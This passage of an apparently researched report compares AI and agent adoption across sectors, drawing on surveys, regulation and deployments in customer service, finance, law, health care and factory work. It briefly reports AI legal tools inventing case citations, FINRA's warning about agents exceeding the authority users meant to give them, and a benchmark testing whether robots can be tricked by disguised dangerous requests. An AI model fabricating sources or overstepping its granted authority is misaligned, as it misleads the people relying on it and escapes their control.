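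Independent data suggest that OpenAI's near-universal use is far from normal. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used their regular survey of American workers and found that in most occupations fewer than half used generative AI for their jobs. Since the survey covers chatbots as well as agents, the share using agents must be lower still. People doing very similar work differed widely in whether they used AI. In an ordinary company, a few lawyers may delegate heavily to agents while colleagues in the same department don't use AI, a difference the department's average would hide. Bick and his co-authors also warn that conversations in AI platform records tend to be sorted into generic activities that many occupations share, which may affect OpenAI's automated labels too.

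## Surveys of AI use by firms and workers in each sector

Records from OpenAI and Anthropic cover only their own customers. Surveys also reach firms that have never bought an AI product, so researchers can use them to rank all sectors of an economy by AI use. But most surveys ask about AI of any kind, so a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that runs agents all day.

### The Census Bureau's survey

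The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main source on AI use by American firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, excluding farms, and divides them into six panels. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business is asked to respond every 12 weeks for a year. About 10% respond, which yields about 20,000 responses every two weeks. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks.

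The U.S. Census Bureau's newest sector figures appear in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The table adds health care data from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), the consultancy Kent Applied's compilation of the survey's results, and late-2025 figures from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note. The manufacturing figure is calculated from the increase Allen reports.

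| Sector | Businesses using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Information (includes software and publishing) | 39.7% | May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% | Late 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | May 2026 |
| All businesses with employees | 19.8% | May 2026 |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | Late 2025 |

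Agriculture, transportation and construction used AI less than the other sectors last winter, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also gives the national figures. Because the survey excludes farms, "agriculture" must mean mainly forestry, fishing and services to farmers.

The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 0.3 percentage points per survey. The Bureau found no statistically significant change in information or finance between December and May. Use in those sectors may still have risen by a point or two, which would be hard to detect because each has far fewer respondents than the whole survey.

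### Two changes of wording

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced its question about AI in producing goods and services with a broader one about AI in any business function, which raised measured use by different amounts in different sectors. Allen's figures imply that the measured rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. The ratio between the two rates so fell from nearly five to less than three, although little can have changed in the firms. Joining the two series would therefore make manufacturers appear to be catching up quickly. A Texas electronics manufacturer quoted in the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) uses AI for simple administrative work such as writing job ads, which counts under the new question but probably wouldn't have counted under the old one.

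The second change came in October 2026, after an executive order on the government's vocabulary. The Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026) quotes the new question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Its examples also differ from those in the November 2025 version, and include generative SI for coding and virtual SI agents for customer service. Because "Super Intelligence" sounds more advanced than AI, a firm that only uses a chatbot might answer no, while the fuller examples might remind other firms of uses they had forgotten.

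In the first survey with the new wording, the national rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the rate in health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. But the health care rate had also fallen by three points between two surveys early in the year that used the same wording.

Comparing each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier is a fairer test because it leaves out differences between panels. Reported AI use rose 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two panels to see the new wording, within the range of 1.8 to 3.2 points for the five panels before them. If the panels contained mostly the same firms each time, the new name has had little effect on the national rate so far. It could still make AI use appear to stall in lagging sectors, because a builder who dictates site notes to a phone may not think of that as super intelligence, while a software firm is unlikely to be confused.

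### What adopters use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The second figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI.

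Among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing, and 57% of adopters used it in three functions or fewer. When Bonney and colleagues asked which tasks generative AI helped employees with, 85% of firms using it named writing or editing. Only 13% named coding (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*), though the share was 34% in information and 24% in professional services. The general adoption rate therefore mostly measures where people write with AI, which makes it a poor basis for predicting where agents will take over work.

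Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of firms used AI only to assist with tasks employees already do. That percentage seems to cover only firms that reported some effect on tasks, since 51.5% of firms using AI told the Bureau that it had not assisted with, replaced or created any task, and Tabarrok reports that 44% of all adopters used it to assist. If so, about a third of all adopters used AI only to assist employees.

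Replacing tasks is closer to what agents do. About 10% of adopters had AI perform a task that an employee used to do. Of those firms, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier, so AI is replacing more tasks at the firms where it replaces any. With an 18% adoption rate, about one American firm in 800 has had AI take over a large number of tasks. But even these firms may be using ordinary software with AI in it, because the Bureau did not ask about agents separately.

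Most adopters have also done little to prepare for agents. Tabarrok notes that 64% of them changed nothing about their business to use AI, 15% trained existing staff and 15% built new workflows. If agents need complementary assets that chatbots don't, most of these firms have yet to build them.

### Why estimates range from 18% to nearly 90%

| Who or what the source measures | Date | Share using AI |
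|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | Winter 2025–26 | 18% (32% weighted by employment) |
| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms whose executives report using AI, in four countries | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
| Firms whose executives report using AI, US only, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
| US businesses on the payment platform Ramp that paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
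| Respondents to a McKinsey survey whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The researchers worked with central banks to persuade senior people to respond. According to Allen, firm size is an important reason surveys differ. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce.

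Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. It raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the 78% that American executives reported. Respondents who don't know whether their business uses AI can't close the gap either. They make up 10–11% of the Census sample, so the unweighted rate would stay below 30% even if all of them worked at firms that use AI.

Census respondents probably also miss much of their colleagues' AI use. In the survey, 41% of employees work at firms whose respondent said some staff use AI for work. Surveys of workers find that about 41% use generative AI themselves. The first share should be much higher, because a firm counts if it has even one user, and most large firms would have at least one. That the two are nearly equal suggests many firms have AI users the respondent doesn't know about. The Census rate is therefore better read as the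 share of firms that knowingly use AI. Knowing use may be closer to what deploying agents requires than merely having an employee who uses AI.

Executives may instead overstate their AI use. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI, now that investors and boards see it as a route to efficiency. European surveys show a similar difference. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). But PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026) describes European Central Bank research in which 70% of surveyed euro-area firms used AI, though only 7% used it intensively.

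High adoption rates are compatible with very light use. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that about nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In November 2025, 12% of American workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, less than a third of the share who used it at all. A sector could have 70% adoption in a survey of executives and still delegate almost no work to agents.

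Ramp's figure measures purchases, so it avoids errors from survey respondents who don't know or exaggerate. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a sample of more than 85,000 businesses, all in Ramp's transaction data. Companies that use a modern payment platform probably adopt other software early too, so the rate is likely to be higher than for American business as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index doesn't count free tools or AI features inside other software, or measure how heavily firms use what they buy.

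Ramp ranks information first, followed by finance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and accommodation and food services. The Census data agree at the top, where information includes software engineering, and near the bottom. However, they show health care above the national average and manufacturing and retail well below it. Part of the reason may be that medical practices get AI through record-keeping software they already pay for, which Ramp's data don't capture.

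### Surveys that ask about agents

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports an early 2025 telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, which asked about agents separately. Of these businesses, 16% used AI, and 7% of those users had "agentic AI", so about 1% of businesses had adopted agents.

DSIT defined agentic AI as systems that can act and make decisions on their own to pursue predefined goals. This resembles the definition of an agent used for Codex or Claude Code, but the department's examples were autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice numbers between two programs. An office with an old automation script could therefore count as using agents. About 13% of the firms with agentic AI said they had used it for more than two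 years, or since before spring 2023, when agents built on language models barely existed. Few of the people DSIT interviewed in depth were familiar with the term "agentic AI".

Agents appear to be more common among information and communication firms than among firms in agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 10% in information and communication used agents, compared with 12% in the other group. But 43% of all information and communication firms used AI, so at least 4% of all firms in that sector had agents. In the other group, the share was only about 2.5% if firms used or planned to use AI about as often as British businesses in general. Both estimates are uncertain because only 59 firms in the whole sample used agents. The second may also include older kinds of automation, which are most likely to be found in factories.

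McKinsey's mid-2025 survey of 1,993 people shows software's lead more clearly. *Agentic AI advances* says that 24% of respondents in the technology industry reported using agents in software engineering, the highest share for any combination of industry and function. IT came next at 22%, followed by product development at 18%. Outside technology, the highest shares included 16% for service operations in media and telecoms and 14% for knowledge management in health care.

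IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes a 2026 report that put agent use at 8% in marketing and sales, 7% in human resources and 5% in legal and compliance, corporate finance and supply chains. In most industries, one or two functions were well above the industry's average. A forecast for health care or insurance as a whole may therefore miss departments where agents are already common. The report also found that 32% of organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Coding agents can therefore affect a firm in any industry before it buys an agent made for that industry.

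Surveys of executives at large companies again give higher figures. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% of 500 senior executives said their organisations use agents, but the survey came from CrewAI, which sells software for building them. The gap between this figure and Britain's 1% reflects rapid change in the months between the surveys, as well as the executive survey's larger firms, looser definition of use and sponsor's commercial interest. Neither figure is a safe starting point for forecasting adoption.

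### Does the order of sectors carry over to agents?

Technology firms lead in both general AI use and agent use. Professional services rank high on both, since they also led in Codex adoption among OpenAI's business customers. Physical sectors are mostly behind on both, apart from the British result. The ranking of business functions differs, though, because marketing is the most common place for AI of any kind, while technology firms use agents most in software engineering and IT.

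A marketing agency might rank near the top on the Census question because every employee drafts copy with a chatbot, even if none of them lets an agent launch a campaign. A logistics company might rank low because few of its drivers write anything, yet still let an agent rebook delayed shipments. Ranking sectors by their use of any AI therefore gives a reasonable first guess about agent use at the extremes, but weak evidence about the sectors in between. A better survey would ask whether software had changed a record, sent a message or made a payment without a person approving it.

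### Is the gap closing?

Several sources repeat the same question over time. The worker figures in the table are approximate because they combine the latest rates with the growth that Allen reports.

| Groups compared | Date | Leading group | Lagging group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service firms and manufacturers, New York region | August 2024 | 25% | 16% | 9 |
| | August 2025 | 40% | 26% | 14 |
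| | August 2026 | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Service firms and manufacturers, Texas | April 2024 | 41% | 28% | 13 |
| | May 2025 | 62% | 49% | 13 |
| | May 2026 | 69% | 57% | 12 |
| Workers in finance and in manufacturing, US | November 2024 | about 48% | about 25% | about 23 |
| | November 2025 | 63% | about 40% | about 23 |

AI use is growing fast in the lagging groups, but mostly at the same pace as in the leading ones. The gap in percentage points is a poor measure of catching up, because if two sectors follow the same S-shaped curve a fixed number of months apart, the gap first widens and then narrows.

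Manufacturers' lag behind service firms in AI use shrank in the New York Fed's region but apparently grew in Texas. In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), manufacturers were about a year behind service firms in 2025. By 2026 they were about six months behind, assuming that service firms' use rose steadily over the year. In Texas the lag seems to have grown from about eight months in May 2025 to about 15 months a year later, when manufacturers had only just reached the level that service firms passed in early 2025. Only 74 Texas manufacturers answered in May 2026, so that result has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

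Sectors also differ more in depth of AI use than in adoption. New York's service firms were about 1.2 times as likely as manufacturers to use AI in 2026. Among firms that had adopted it, the median share of workers using it was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing, a ratio of 2.4. Even among service firms, only about 5% described AI as a major strategic investment.

The only sign that other sectors are rapidly catching up with technology companies in their use of agents comes from a survey of product chiefs at large American companies, reported in PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*. Between August and November 2025, the share using or piloting agents rose from 4.3% to 25% in services and from almost none to nearly 20% in goods and manufacturing, compared with 31% among technology companies. Firms are unlikely to have reorganised work that quickly, so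 some of the rise probably reflects small pilots, or existing software that vendors had begun to call an agent.

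## Customer service, finance, law, health care and physical work compared

Individual deployments are better evidence of autonomy than surveys, because courts, regulators and reporters often record who had to approve what. A survey can count the firms that use agents, but it can't show whether an agent issues a refund itself or prepares one for a clerk to approve. The recorded deployments are a skewed sample, since a deployment usually attracts attention when it is the first of its kind or when it goes wrong, so the evidence for all five sectors is probably missing successful deployments that drew little attention.

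### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant for customer chats in early 2024. The assistant could process refunds and returns without an employee, and customers could ask for a person instead. Klarna said it handled two-thirds of chats in its first month. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that the company began recruiting human agents again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs. Klarna kept the assistant but changed its view of how many people it could do without.

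In mid-2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts, which it linked to a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank workers' union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. The bank apologised and withdrew the cuts in August, within weeks of announcing them.

The share of chats an agent closes can overstate how much staff time it saves. Suppose a company receives 1,000 chats that take staff 11 minutes each on average, or 11,000 minutes in all. An agent closes 670 of them, but these are mostly simple ones that used to take 7 minutes on average. Staff still have 6,310 minutes of work, a saving of 43%. If one in ten of the customers whose chats the agent closed comes back and needs a person for 19 minutes, the saving falls to 31%. A company that had cut two-thirds of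 its staff would then have less than half the people it needs.

A query counted as "handled by AI" may be one the agent solved or one the customer gave up on. The share of queries handled by AI is highest where questions are predictable. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of queries, but those queries come from IBM's own staff.

Nobody knows how often companies bring people back. Illingworth says 32% of American managers have rehired for a role they had cut because of AI, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) says that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers rehired some or regretted the decision. Neither figure measures how much work went back to people, since a firm that cuts 200 jobs and refills five would count as a reversal. Reversals may also be undercounted because, as Bussewitz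 notes, companies don't always publicise them.

Few laws limit what a customer service agent may do, but the company is liable for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A large company can absorb many errors of that size, so it may reasonably let an agent act and pay for the mistakes.

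### Finance

Software already moves money without a person, mostly through narrow models that are older than language-model agents. Card issuers' systems block suspicious payments. Upstart, an American online lender, told investors in early 2025 that about nine in ten of the loans it arranged went from application to funding with no human involvement. These systems choose among a few actions, such as approving, declining or referring a case to a person, so a lender can test them on past cases. An agent that reads invoices and decides whom to pay can make many more kinds of mistakes.

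Language-model agents have begun making payments under tight limits. In March 2026 the Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard announced a live purchase completed by an agent through the bank's ordinary payment system. They ran it in a controlled setting, with limits and permissions fixed beforehand, and did not offer the service to customers at that point. The purchase shows that an agent can make a payment through a regulated bank, but one transaction is too few to estimate how often agents would pay the wrong person.

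Financial regulators have mostly left responsibility with the firm. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. In its oversight report of December 2025, it warned about agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. A broker that uses an agent therefore has to be able to reconstruct what the agent did and check that the result was right.

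Banks also have to check their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank supervisor, told banks to have people independent of a model's developers test it before use, question its assumptions and compare its predictions with what later happened. This procedure works well for a model that estimates the chance of default but poorly for an agent built on another company's language model, because the bank can't inspect the training data, the supplier may replace the model, and the same instruction can lead to different actions. A bank could still run the whole agent on a fixed set of recorded cases after every update, much as software teams rerun their tests.

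Some financial rules require safeguards that don't depend on an AI model being right. American brokers with direct access to stock exchanges must have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for breaking this rule, after faulty trading software lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

A cap on payments protects against an agent's mistakes in the same way. If nobody checks the agent's payments, the delegation formula reduces to gain = pV − (1 − p)L, which breaks even when p = L/(L + V). If automating a payment saves 5 units and the cap limits any loss to 500, the agent must be right 99% of the time to break even. With a cap of 10,000, it must be right 99.95% of the time. Raising the cap twentyfold cuts the allowable error rate to about a twentieth, and a bank would need many more test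 payments to confirm that rate.

American consumer law, which was not written with agents in mind, normally limits a customer's loss to $50 if they promptly report an unauthorised electronic transfer. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Someone who gives an agent a bank login may therefore have little protection if it pays the wrong company, though it isn't clear whether software counts as a "person". Until banks or courts settle the question, agents are likely to get permission to make payments from company accounts before personal ones, because the parties can agree by contract who bears the loss.

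Banks that rely on the same models or suppliers might also make the same mistakes at once, a risk Kikuchi calls "algorithmic coupling." The evidence for it is indirect. Banks did better when banks of similar size mentioned generative AI in their filings, but similar banks also share markets and customers, and Kikuchi didn't observe any decisions that AI made.

### Law

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents, and takes each step only after the client approves it. The regulator said the system could not propose case law, because language models often invent it, and that named solicitors were ultimately accountable for its work.

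Garfield's prices show why supervision matters. It charged £2 for a polite reminder letter, and if a solicitor's time is worth £200 an hour, a one-minute check costs more than that. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. However good the drafts are, the business can grow only if the regulator and the firm's insurer accept sampling.

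Elsewhere in law, agents mostly prepare work that a lawyer must sign. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments are warranted. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's duties of competence and supervision to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

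Courts at first imposed small penalties for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama thought that fines weren't working. A lawyer at Butler Snow, a large firm, had put citations fabricated by ChatGPT into two filings. The judge disqualified three of the firm's lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. A month earlier, the High Court in London had warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police.

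In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California insurance case, one law firm used AI tools, including legal research products, to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which used it to write the brief. Neither firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two referred to cases that didn't exist. When the court-appointed official asked about those two, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained several AI errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Because two firms had worked on the brief, it looked reviewed, so the person who received it had less reason to check it. In the delegation formula, d (the chance that checking catches an error) can fall as more people handle the work, if each assumes that someone else has checked.

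The peer-reviewed *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that leading specialised legal research tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. The study tested products from 2024, and the models behind them have improved a great deal since then.

In law, drafting is an easier place for agents to start than research because the work is easier to check. A client can check a demand for an unpaid invoice by comparing a name, a date and a sum with records already at hand, while a lawyer checking a research memo has to read the cases and consider whether an important one is missing.

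A company that sells AI legal services without a licensed lawyer takes the legal risk itself. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A settlement that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a human lawyer.

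### Health care

Utah is testing whether a regulator can grant autonomy in steps. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a health technology start-up, use an AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), so even a narrow permission could cover a lot of work. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

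The system can renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The state's agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), also requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and how it will use their information.

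In the first phase, the system assesses each renewal, but a licensed physician reviews every one before it goes to a pharmacy, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) told the state's medical board. This phase therefore probably saves physicians little time, and most of the benefit depends on later phases. The state plans to reduce human review gradually if the system stays within safety thresholds (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*).

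The results so far cover five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Yesil puts agreement at 97% after a second review. The first reviewer therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, and about 2 in 100 remained after the second review.

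At launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The trial used a different measure, but the gap between the two results is a reason to prefer the trial's figures to the company's. However, the trial's sample was small and its reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

Agreement with physicians is also weak evidence of safety. If one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, a trial of 250 renewals has a 78% chance of including no such case, and a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 3,000 renewals. Harm may also appear months after the reviewer approves a renewal.

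The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to TechTarget, the board asked the state to suspend the programme because a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the state kept it running. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) then considered whether to require access to a patient's electronic health record, and compared the information available to the system with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Without the record, a system might miss a recent blood test that the patient forgets to mention.

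Other companies in Utah's programme are working on refills for chronic disease, and one, Nolla Health, is working on initial prescriptions for acne. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so it is a larger step than a renewal.

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. A 2025 randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, with 238 physicians at UCLA Health, found that one scribe cut the time spent writing notes by nearly 10% relative to a control group, while another made no clear difference. The physician still reviews and signs each note. An error the physician misses is often easier to correct in a note than in a prescription, but the next clinician still relies on the note.

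Software that diagnoses patients in the United States usually needs clearance as a medical device. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, most of them in radiology, where a specialist normally reads the image as well. Since 2018, the FDA has allowed one exception, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a specialist's interpretation. In its main trial, with 900 patients, it detected 87% of cases and gave a correct negative result to about 90% of people without the disease. The maker carries malpractice insurance for the software's results, and doctors can bill for the test under a dedicated payment code.

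LumineticsCore has most of what an AI scribe or a general medical agent lacks, namely a fixed question, a measured error rate, an insurer and a fee. The fee matters because American health insurers mostly pay for services that clinicians provide. A clinic that buys a scribe gets no extra fee, so it has to recover the cost from the time the scribe saves.

Rules can also differ for approvals and refusals. Since January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has run a trial in six states in which companies use AI to review requests for certain procedures in advance. Software can help to approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so without this rule they would have a reason to let software refuse care.

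### Physical work

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of robots on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) gives the fullest description. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, took metal parts from randomly filled bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, a job called kitting. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the work, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate and called the trial a proof of concept.

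Abel points out that a human worker makes almost no errors at this task. How far the robot falls short depends on whether its 96% success rate is per part or per tray. If it is per part and a tray holds ten parts, only 66% of trays would be completely right, rather than 96%.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that DeepMind also didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. With 50 attempts, 48 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 87% to 99%. With 1,000 attempts at the same success rate, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Before letting the robot work unsupervised, a factory manager would need to know how many attempts it made and whether it detected its mistakes.

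The way the robots learned gives more reason to expect fast diffusion. Robot makers have little recorded data on physical movement, so DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate thousands of simulated attempts and digital copies of the workplace. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line, according to 宋. If other factory tasks transfer equally well, the shortage of data will hold back robots less than it has so far. For now only Google's robotics partners can use the model, and it has no public price or release date.

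DeepMind says it aims to give technicians more time for complex assembly, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The benchmark tests whether someone can trick a robot by disguising a dangerous request as a routine task. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, a robot that falls for such a trick could injure the person next to it.

Ford has already found that automated inspection needs experienced people. Bussewitz reports that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality tools fell short. Illingworth quotes a Ford vice president who said the company had mistakenly assumed that giving AI the design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Ford still credits AI with part of its recent quality gains, so the engineers seem to have complemented the tools rather than replaced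 them.

The most autonomous physical machines in wide use are driverless taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, though remote staff can send the car guidance. In California, Waymo needs permits from two state agencies. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, reported in a peer-reviewed 2025 study that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of road.

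In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Every car had the same fault, and one update could correct them all, whereas hiring a better driver improves only one car. Machines that share software can therefore build or lose a good safety record much faster than a workforce can.

### Which characteristic goes with autonomy

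The table ranks the sectors from 1 to 5 on each characteristic, with 1 the most favourable to autonomy. The last column ranks observed autonomy, with 1 the highest. The ranks are rough judgements based on the deployments described here. The physical row covers only factory work, because driverless taxis would score very differently.

| Sector | Ease of checking | Cost of an error | Legal limits | Digital records | Observed autonomy |
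|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3: some customers complain, others give up | 1: usually a refund or an apology | 2: few, but the company is liable | 2: chat and order histories | 1: closes many cases alone |
| Finance | 2: payments can be reconciled, advice can't | 3: potentially large, but caps limit it | 3: the firm stays responsible and must test its models | 1: nearly complete | 2: narrow systems lend and block payments alone, agents pay within set limits |
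| Law | 4: citations are easy to check, arguments are hard | 4: a lost case or a sanctioned lawyer | 4: a lawyer must answer for the work | 3: documents are digital, many facts are not | 4: drafts, with approval before each step |
| Health care | 5: harm may appear months later | 5: injury or death | 5: licences, device rules and temporary waivers | 4: digital but split between providers | 5: drafts notes and recommends renewals, with a few approved exceptions |
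| Factory work | 1: a part is in the right slot or it isn't | 2: a delay or a wrong part | 1: machine safety rules, no professional licence | 5: little data on physical movement | 3: does one task alone in a trial |

The seriousness of an error tracks observed autonomy best, with a rank correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for legal limits and 0.6 for both ease of checking and digital records. Ranking factory work above finance in autonomy is also defensible, and would raise the first two correlations to 1.0 and 0.9 without changing their order.

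The effects of law and of potential harm are hard to separate, because legislators write the strictest rules where mistakes do the most damage. Driverless taxis and LumineticsCore are useful exceptions, because they work without a person approving each decision even though their errors can blind or kill people. In both cases a regulator permitted the machine to do a defined job, and the company could measure how often the machine failed. The risk of serious harm may therefore delay autonomy until someone has measured the failure rate and agreed to be liable for the failures, as Utah is attempting with prescription renewals.

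Five sectors are too few to show which characteristic best predicts agent autonomy. If the sectors were ranked at random on four unrelated characteristics, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one ranking would reach a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking by autonomy. The real risk of being misled is higher, because whoever assigns the ranks already knows which sectors use agents most freely. Sectors are also broad categories. A prescribing system has less in common with an AI scribe, which is also used in health care, than with a loan model in finance. A better test would score several hundred tasks on each characteristic before recording how much agents do alone.

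## Forecasts and the fast and slow scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI able to do all office work may well arrive before 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about when AI will be widely used and the second is about when it will be able to do the work. The two groups mainly disagree about how long a sector takes to hand over work once an agent can do it.

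### The slow case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a 2025 essay of the same name that he co-wrote, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In coding, the method was the language model, the product was the AI code editor, and the early users are people making simple apps for themselves.

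Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, and the British magazine Prospect describes two of the essay's examples. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads. Users then need time to learn, and institutions can take generations to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Adoption comes last in safety-critical work, because a failed trial can hurt people and a regulator has to accept the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will need decades to transform most fields.

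Slow adoption could also slow the technology itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the essay as arguing that each generation of AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the one before, because models need feedback from real work to improve at it.

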